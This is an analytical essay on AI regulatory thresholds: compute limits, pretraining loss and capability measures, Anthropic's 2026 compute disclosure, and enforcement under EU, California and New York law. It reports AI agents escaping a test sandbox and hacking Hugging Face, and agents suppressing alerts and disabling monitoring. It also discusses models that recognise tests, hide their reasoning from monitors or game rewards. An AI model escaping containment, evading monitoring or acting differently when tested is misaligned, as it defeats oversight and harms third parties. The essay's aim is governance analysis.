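*E* = *a* × *C*

where *C* is actual training compute and *a* is the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose better methods triple *a* every year. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations can cut it to just under 10^26, and better methods will make up the difference in two months. Cutting from 2 × 10^26 takes about seven and a half months to make up. Dodging the threshold is therefore expensive for a developer far above it and cheap for one slightly above.

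Heim and Koessler distinguish such improvements in efficiency from circumvention because they happen gradually across the field and are not attempts to avoid the law. The distinction matters for judging a developer's motives, but the law does not cover a model below the threshold in either case.

Some AI companies have supported compute thresholds. In 2023 Microsoft suggested that one might be "the best option on offer today", and OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, as Pistillo and colleagues report. Companies may prefer compute partly because it is predictable, so they can decide whether to enter the law's scope before paying to train a model. A regulator's judgment about a finished model could surprise them.

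### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon stop identifying high-risk models.

Part of her evidence is that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. She gives the example of Falcon 180B, which Llama 3 8B overtook within a year. By the formula, Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens required 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens required 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many, but better data and methods more than made up the difference.

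Hooker also points out that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. A regulator worried that a model could help with biological weapons can't learn much about that ability from a small improvement in average text prediction. She also cites the gains from fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning.

Heim and Koessler reply that her paper raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. A filter only has to select a group that includes most of the dangerous models, not rank models by danger, because the others can be exempted after evaluation. They add that other laws can address some risks from small models, and that efficiency improves gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

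This reply works well against the complaint that compute is imprecise. In the Falcon example, both models are below 10^25, so neither would have triggered any of these thresholds, whichever ranked higher. The reply works less well against the problem of dangerous models that the filter misses. An evaluation can correct the mistake of including a harmless model, but a dangerous model that the law wrongly excludes gets no evaluation unless a body such as the European Commission has the power to order one. The EU's law therefore fits the idea of a first filter better than the American laws, which have no way to bring in a model below the threshold.

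Epoch AI, a research organization, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability but warns that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it over time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. The warning depends on developers continuing to use more compute for each model.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

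On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Developers usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them was a competitive disadvantage.

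Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not fully explain how it counted. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This leaves open whether it also includes synthetic data or the training of any teacher models. In the earlier example, counting these raised the total from 1.2 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26.

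The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. He had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26, but now thinks some used less than 10^26, and has revised his assumptions about numerical precision, chip utilization and model size to fit. Even a careful outsider can apparently be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a regulator would need records from the developer or cloud provider to check a figure near the threshold.

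Most of all, the disclosure undermines the expectation that frontier models' training compute would keep rising. Growing fourfold a year from the level of Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024, it would have reached about 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. Most of Anthropic's models that year used less than a tenth of that. Heim and Koessler could treat the details of how compute is counted as unimportant while the largest models were quickly passing each threshold. Those details matter much more if capable models stay near or below 10^26.

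It also supports Hooker's prediction about fixed numbers, at least for 10^26, because some of the world's best models in 2026 fell below a figure that legislators had chosen to identify the best models. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's data on pretraining loss on the same day. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). But he doubts that the total compute for one training run indicates how capable a model is.

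Anthropic benefits somewhat from this account because it makes the company's researchers look unusually efficient. But McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and the company supports lowering it, according to IT之家. A developer trying to escape regulation would have had little reason to publish the figure.

A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold, and the Commission could designate one below it that used 5 × 10^24. Under California's SB 53, one model above 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the law covers the company if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its models below the threshold, however capable they are. A developer as efficient as Anthropic that kept every model just below 10^26 would have no duties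 under SB 53.

As evidence of the gap, McCandlish cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside the rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may have been referring to the seriousness of the incident rather than the model's compute, because the law also limits which incidents developers must report. If so, lowering the compute threshold would not have made the law cover the hack.

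Kaplan expects the gap to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Such a developer could still use far more than 10^26 operations a year across its experiments and smaller runs. The EU's building directive deals with a similar problem by adding up all the boilers that serve one system. New York's original developer test also added up spending, but only on frontier models, so a developer with no single run above 10^26 would have had nothing to count. A threshold that counted all of a developer's research would be harder to stay below, but it would also cover companies that train many small, harmless models.

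## Capability measurements as a trigger for AI rules

A law could also base its threshold on what a model can do, regardless of how many operations were used to train it. Such a law would still cover an efficient developer that kept every model below 10^26 operations. AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for shared or legal thresholds, but they disagree about what to measure.

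### Dangerous abilities, general scores and risk estimates

A capability threshold can be based on one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or on a general score, such as a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. An example of a risk threshold in US aviation is that the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

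Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

A simplified example shows how a risk limit becomes a capability limit. Suppose *n* groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a model raises each group's chance of success by *u*, and safeguards block a share *s* of its help. The added chance of an attack is roughly

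*n* × *u* × (1 − *s*)

If society accepts an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and 20 groups try, *u* can be at most 5 in a million without safeguards. With safeguards that block 99% of the help, it can be 5 in 10,000. The acceptable level of ability therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, and also on the guess that 20 groups will try. Even at 5 in 10,000, a trial that gave people the model's help would need about 2,000 participants to produce one extra success on average.

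A threshold for a named ability helps regulators identify the right safeguard, but it covers only dangers that somebody has foreseen. Regulators can use a general score as a warning of unforeseen dangers, but they can learn little from it about which safeguard to require.

### One company threshold from test to safeguard

Company policies mostly base their thresholds on dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes their capability thresholds as points where a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model and limits on who can use it and how.

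One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In 2026 METR studied how close the company was to that threshold, using benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

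The size of such a speed-up depends partly on when the analyst thinks it began. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives an earlier example from Anthropic's internal capability index. If the faster period starts with the model Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four. A rule triggered when growth reaches triple its old rate would therefore apply only if the analyst chose Opus 4.6 as the starting point.

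Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and on 10 November the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had. Anthropic's policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

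Acting on an expectation is more cautious because the company doesn't have to wait for clear data. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

By the end of November Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had also begun to restrict its most sensitive training to specially protected computing clusters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps toward a law he proposes. Anthropic itself thus defined the threshold, judged that the company had crossed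 it and chose the response. By contrast, a French building owner may calculate the payback period, but the government sets the formula, the limit and the duty.

### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published an article in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a general score, pretraining loss, as a shared metric. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts held-out text or code at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

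At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *T* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*

Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.60. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

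Pachocki reports losses on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then for a loss of *L*, *e*^(−*L*) is the typical probability the model assigned to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
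| Later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

A chatbot and a model that solves open mathematics problems differ by only about ten percentage points in the third column. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

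### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Developers would then set further limits in the same way. He hasn't said what the first limit should be.

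OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support using capability measurements to trigger AI rules. They call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ". They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

A limit on loss, unlike a limit on training compute, doesn't become outdated as better pretraining methods let developers reach the same loss with fewer operations. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training turn the model into a product.

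Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different test texts and train on different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Loss also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases capability without reducing loss. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

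The comparison problem is partly technical, because models split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a piece of code into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 200 with a loss of 1.00, each has a total loss of 200 and they predict the code equally well. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens fixes this. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft has suggested such a measure. Microsoft also published a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, using OpenAI's test text and the same way of splitting it. Developers can evidently produce comparable figures if they share a test, but a shared test is easier to prepare for.

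The meaning of a loss limit depends on the minimum possible loss, which is unknown. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.6. Near the minimum, small improvements in loss correspond to large gains in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Advances outside pretraining are the biggest problem for a limit based on loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have reflected little of the company's progress in that period.

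### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

He compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models. Lower loss is better, so a limit of 0.88 stops any model with a loss below that. The last column shows the effect of setting the limit on the index score instead.

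| Model | Loss | Index score | Loss limit of 0.88 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | allowed | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed | stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed | stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped | allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 and allows o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit doesn't help, because any loss limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. The o-series models score higher largely because of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had raised a similar objection to laws based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more capable AI.

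Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training draws them out, which suggests a defense of the loss limit. GPT-4.5 might have surpassed o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, in which case a limit of 0.88 would have stopped the model with more potential. That is a good reason to examine models with low loss, but not a reason to ignore o3, which was actually the most capable of the four.

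An index can also mislead regulators about specific skills. GPT-4.5 scores 4 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, yet Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care more about coding ability than the overall score.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that they could change the figure by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. For example, a developer might leave data similar to the test text out of training, which would raise the model's loss without making it much less useful. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look worse.

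Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If the training tasks reward the wrong behavior, a model can learn to chase the score or pursue goals its developer didn't intend. He cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which fall as pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is fairly weak evidence that larger pretraining runs make models safer, because the models may differ in other ways and, as Kaplan notes, are increasingly aware of being tested.

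Kaplan prefers a mix of measures:

- capability indexes that test models after all their training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

This would cover o3, but a law would still need a rule for combining the measures. If any one measure could trigger the duty, developers would have trouble gaming the rule, but a single faulty test could stop a harmless model. If the duty applied only when every measure was met, one faulty test could let a dangerous model through.

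Some of the measures also need rules that define which work counts. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A 50% threshold would be met if the law counted all work Claude took part in, but not if it counted only the work Claude led.

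### How far regulators can trust the tests

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

A common model of test scores shows why this makes measurements imprecise. It assumes that the share of tasks a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

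share solved = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

Here *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If *D* is 140 and *k* is 0.15, a model with an ability of 140 solves 50% of the tasks and one with 145 solves 68%, so the test separates them easily. Models with abilities of 170 and 175 solve 98.9% and 99.5%. On a test of 300 tasks, they differ by about two tasks, which could be due to luck or a few badly written tasks.

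METR's best-known measure has this problem. It estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR could say only that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed "at least" 16 hours. General indexes are more precise, but not exact. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

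A law with a capability threshold would therefore have to specify which end of the range counts. With a threshold of 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would be below it on the central estimate and above it on the upper one. Using the lower end would give developers a reason to run weak tests, since a wider range makes it harder to prove that a model has crossed the threshold. Using the upper end would burden a larger number of harmless models, but it would give developers a reason to pay for harder tests that narrow the range. The upper end seems the better choice if the law requires further evaluation, but harsher if it requires developers to stop.

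Models that recognize tests create errors that wider testing may not fix. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, whereas a boiler can't reduce its output when an inspector arrives. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and current methods of checking alignment to get worse. Kaplan adds that more capable models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down for a monitor to read. He still thinks monitors can help catch particular acts, such as tampering with an evaluation, if they improve along with the models.

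Developers also run many of the tests themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 finding on the risks of automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR, unlike the public, could question the company and read a draft internal review. If a test result could block a product worth billions of dollars, the developer would have a strong reason to choose favorable tests.

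Government testing would reduce this conflict of interest, but only if the agency had enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a US proposal to require CAISI, the AI testing body at the federal standards agency NIST, to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release a model if CAISI had not finished testing it by a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models would therefore be released before testing was complete.

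### Amodei's five principles for a law

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that regulation start with compute thresholds and eventually move to capability thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The details below come from Mynavi News and from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a full summary.

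| Principle | What the law would require | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | assessments of new frontier models; publication of serious incidents | before training, internal use and release |
| Testing and audits | tests by government or licensed bodies | authorities could block a model that poses unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | access similar to an employee's for independent evaluators | at every frontier company |
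| Waiting period | about 60 to 90 days before a model helps improve future frontier models | after a significant gain in capability |
| Pacing the frontier | safeguards that match the model's capability | above thresholds that an agency sets |

The fifth principle sets the clearest capability threshold. Under it, an agency such as CAISI could stop the training or use of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute.

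The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Its trigger is a change in capability rather than a fixed level, so the law would have to define a "significant" gain. If the threshold were 5 index points, a developer could avoid the wait by training a series of models that each improved by 4 points, unless the agency added the gains together. Gains that small would also be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

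Anthropic has begun its own trial of a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls that wait hopelessly short and considers a case in which runaway self-improvement takes six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer waits would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

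Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American companies, leaving Chinese ones free to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if all progress stopped during them. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. But a wait long enough to satisfy Häggström would make Hot Air's objection much stronger.

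Other critics doubt the regulators who would apply the thresholds. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that established companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators can't reliably judge case by case how dangerous a model is, so an approval process might only legitimize dangerous development.

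The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting the share of compute that companies use to develop frontier models. They could use the rest to serve existing models or study safety. The group accepts that risk-based regulation would be ideal if done well, but thinks it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than a compute limit. The limit is also easier to verify, but better training methods would weaken it over time. The Institute for Progress suggests a conditional rule in which crossing a threshold for risky automated research would create incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as to spreading existing AI more widely.

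Hot Air says Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is bank supervision. That kind of supervision has a mixed record, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, hesitated to act. A threshold that requires action could overcome such hesitation if the measurement were clear, but an evaluator whose measurement gave a range of 5 to 66 hours would probably hesitate too.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm, a restriction that Amodei rejects in his fifth principle. This is a reason to watch Anthropic's lobbying, but it doesn't count against the principles.

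### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead of a conditional limit. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal regulations were in place, according to Common Dreams. Reason magazine reports in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026) that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits.

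A ban on superintelligence has to define what counts as surpassing humans. If surpassing them in one field were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's models have solved problems that mathematicians had thought about for years. A ban that required superiority in every field might take effect only after a dangerous system existed. The ban could apply earlier if it were based on precursor traits, which are expected to appear before superintelligence, but it would cover more current systems the more common those traits were, which is Reason's objection.

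The wording of a precursor trait matters as much as the number in a compute threshold. Suppose a law listed "contributes to building its successor" as a precursor trait. The law would ban Claude, which already takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development. If the trait were instead "builds its successor without human involvement", the law would not cover Claude, because current systems can't do this, according to Amodei.

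In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban wouldn't have to define superintelligence, but it would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. A researcher who approves an AI system's plans without understanding them is only formally involved, and a benchmark score for the finished model wouldn't show whether the researcher had understood the plans.

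## What AI developers must do above a threshold, and how it is enforced

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to assess risks, write down how they will address them and report serious incidents. None of the main laws with a compute threshold requires a developer to be able to shut its model down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and no US law required OpenAI to report it as an AI safety incident. Members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed controls that the existing laws lack.

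### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 52 also requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute condition, or of learning that it will.

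A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for the first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

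Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

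| Requirement | Look or act | EU, above 10^25 | California, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator of a covered model | look | within two weeks | no |
| Test the model | look | yes, including adversarial tests | as the developer's framework provides |
| Write a safety framework | look | under the code, for the AI Office | large developers, published |
| Report on each new model | look | under the code, to the AI Office | yes, published |
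| Report incidents | look | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours |
| Assess risks from internal use | look | part of the overall risk assessment | large developers, usually every three months |
| Reduce the risks found | act | yes | as the framework provides |
| Protect the model from theft | act | yes | as the framework provides |
| Keep the ability to shut the model down | act | no | no |

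The EU and California differ mainly in the actions they require. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies say. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Publication discourages weak promises somewhat, because customers and critics can compare companies' promises.

California's SB 53 is more explicit about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that such a model evades the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments. This matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it. But the law doesn't require the company to log what the model does.

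New York's final act copies most of California's duties. It shortens the usual incident deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to AEI, the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

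### How the duties compare with building controls

AI laws could require functions similar to those the EU's building directive requires of building control systems, and an inspector could check several of these functions in much the same way.

| Building function | Closest AI equivalent | Required above a compute threshold? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log energy use continuously | Log what models do, including inside the company | no explicit duty | choose past runs at random and ask for their logs |
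| Detect losses and alert staff | Detect misbehavior and alert staff | California's frameworks must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents | stage a harmless incident and time the alert |
| Allow for adjusting the system | Restrict, slow down or stop a model | no | hold a shutdown drill |

The directive also requires that controls exchange data with other equipment. This requirement has no useful AI equivalent, since safe testing often depends on keeping systems apart.

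For logs, a fairly small inspection could be effective if the inspector chose the sample. Suppose a share *q* of a company's internal model runs has no monitoring, and the inspector picks *n* runs at random. The chance of finding at least one unmonitored run is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 5% of runs are unmonitored, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance could be zero if the company chooses the sample. The CEN checklist for buildings has this weakness because the owner chooses the rooms whose data the inspector examines.

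Other duties are harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a risk assessment exists, but judging whether it is right takes expertise and access to the model. An AI model may also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A single successful spot check is therefore weaker evidence of compliance for an AI model than for a heating system, which doesn't interfere with its own meter. Logs would be more reliable if the company kept them on equipment that the model couldn't reach.

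The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging and a way for people to stop a system, but only for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, regardless of how much compute went into the system. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required a "kill switch" for models above a compute threshold, and the bill's successor dropped the idea, as Fisher Phillips notes.

### Fines and enforcement so far

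The maximum fines differ enormously. The third column shows what they would mean for a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

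This developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If complying with SB 53 meant delaying a release by a day, the delay could cost far more than the fine, so the law relies heavily on reputation and on the threat of fines for several violations at once. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a startup that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. The French rule on building controls apparently has no penalty either.

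The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest thing to a shutdown power in any of the three laws. Developers that released their models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can start by questioning a company confidentially, so the number of fines in the first few months is a poor measure of how actively it supervises.

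The first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

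This dispute shows a weakness in enforcing a company's own promises. The company writes the rule, so it can word it loosely and then argue for the reading that suits it.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the reporting system works, because incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from the state's public records law, according to California Legislature records. Some secrecy is justified, since a report might describe an unfixed security flaw. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information, which should at least show whether developers are reporting anything.

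California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI's poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the challenged practices, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

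Neither of those laws has a compute threshold, and general laws like these can therefore cover conduct that a threshold law misses. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court that counted each misled customer separately could reach a much larger total. The disadvantage of general laws is that developers learn what the law requires only after a court has ruled, which may take years.

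### The Hugging Face incident

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off some of their usual safeguards and placed the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped, apparently concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to attack another company.

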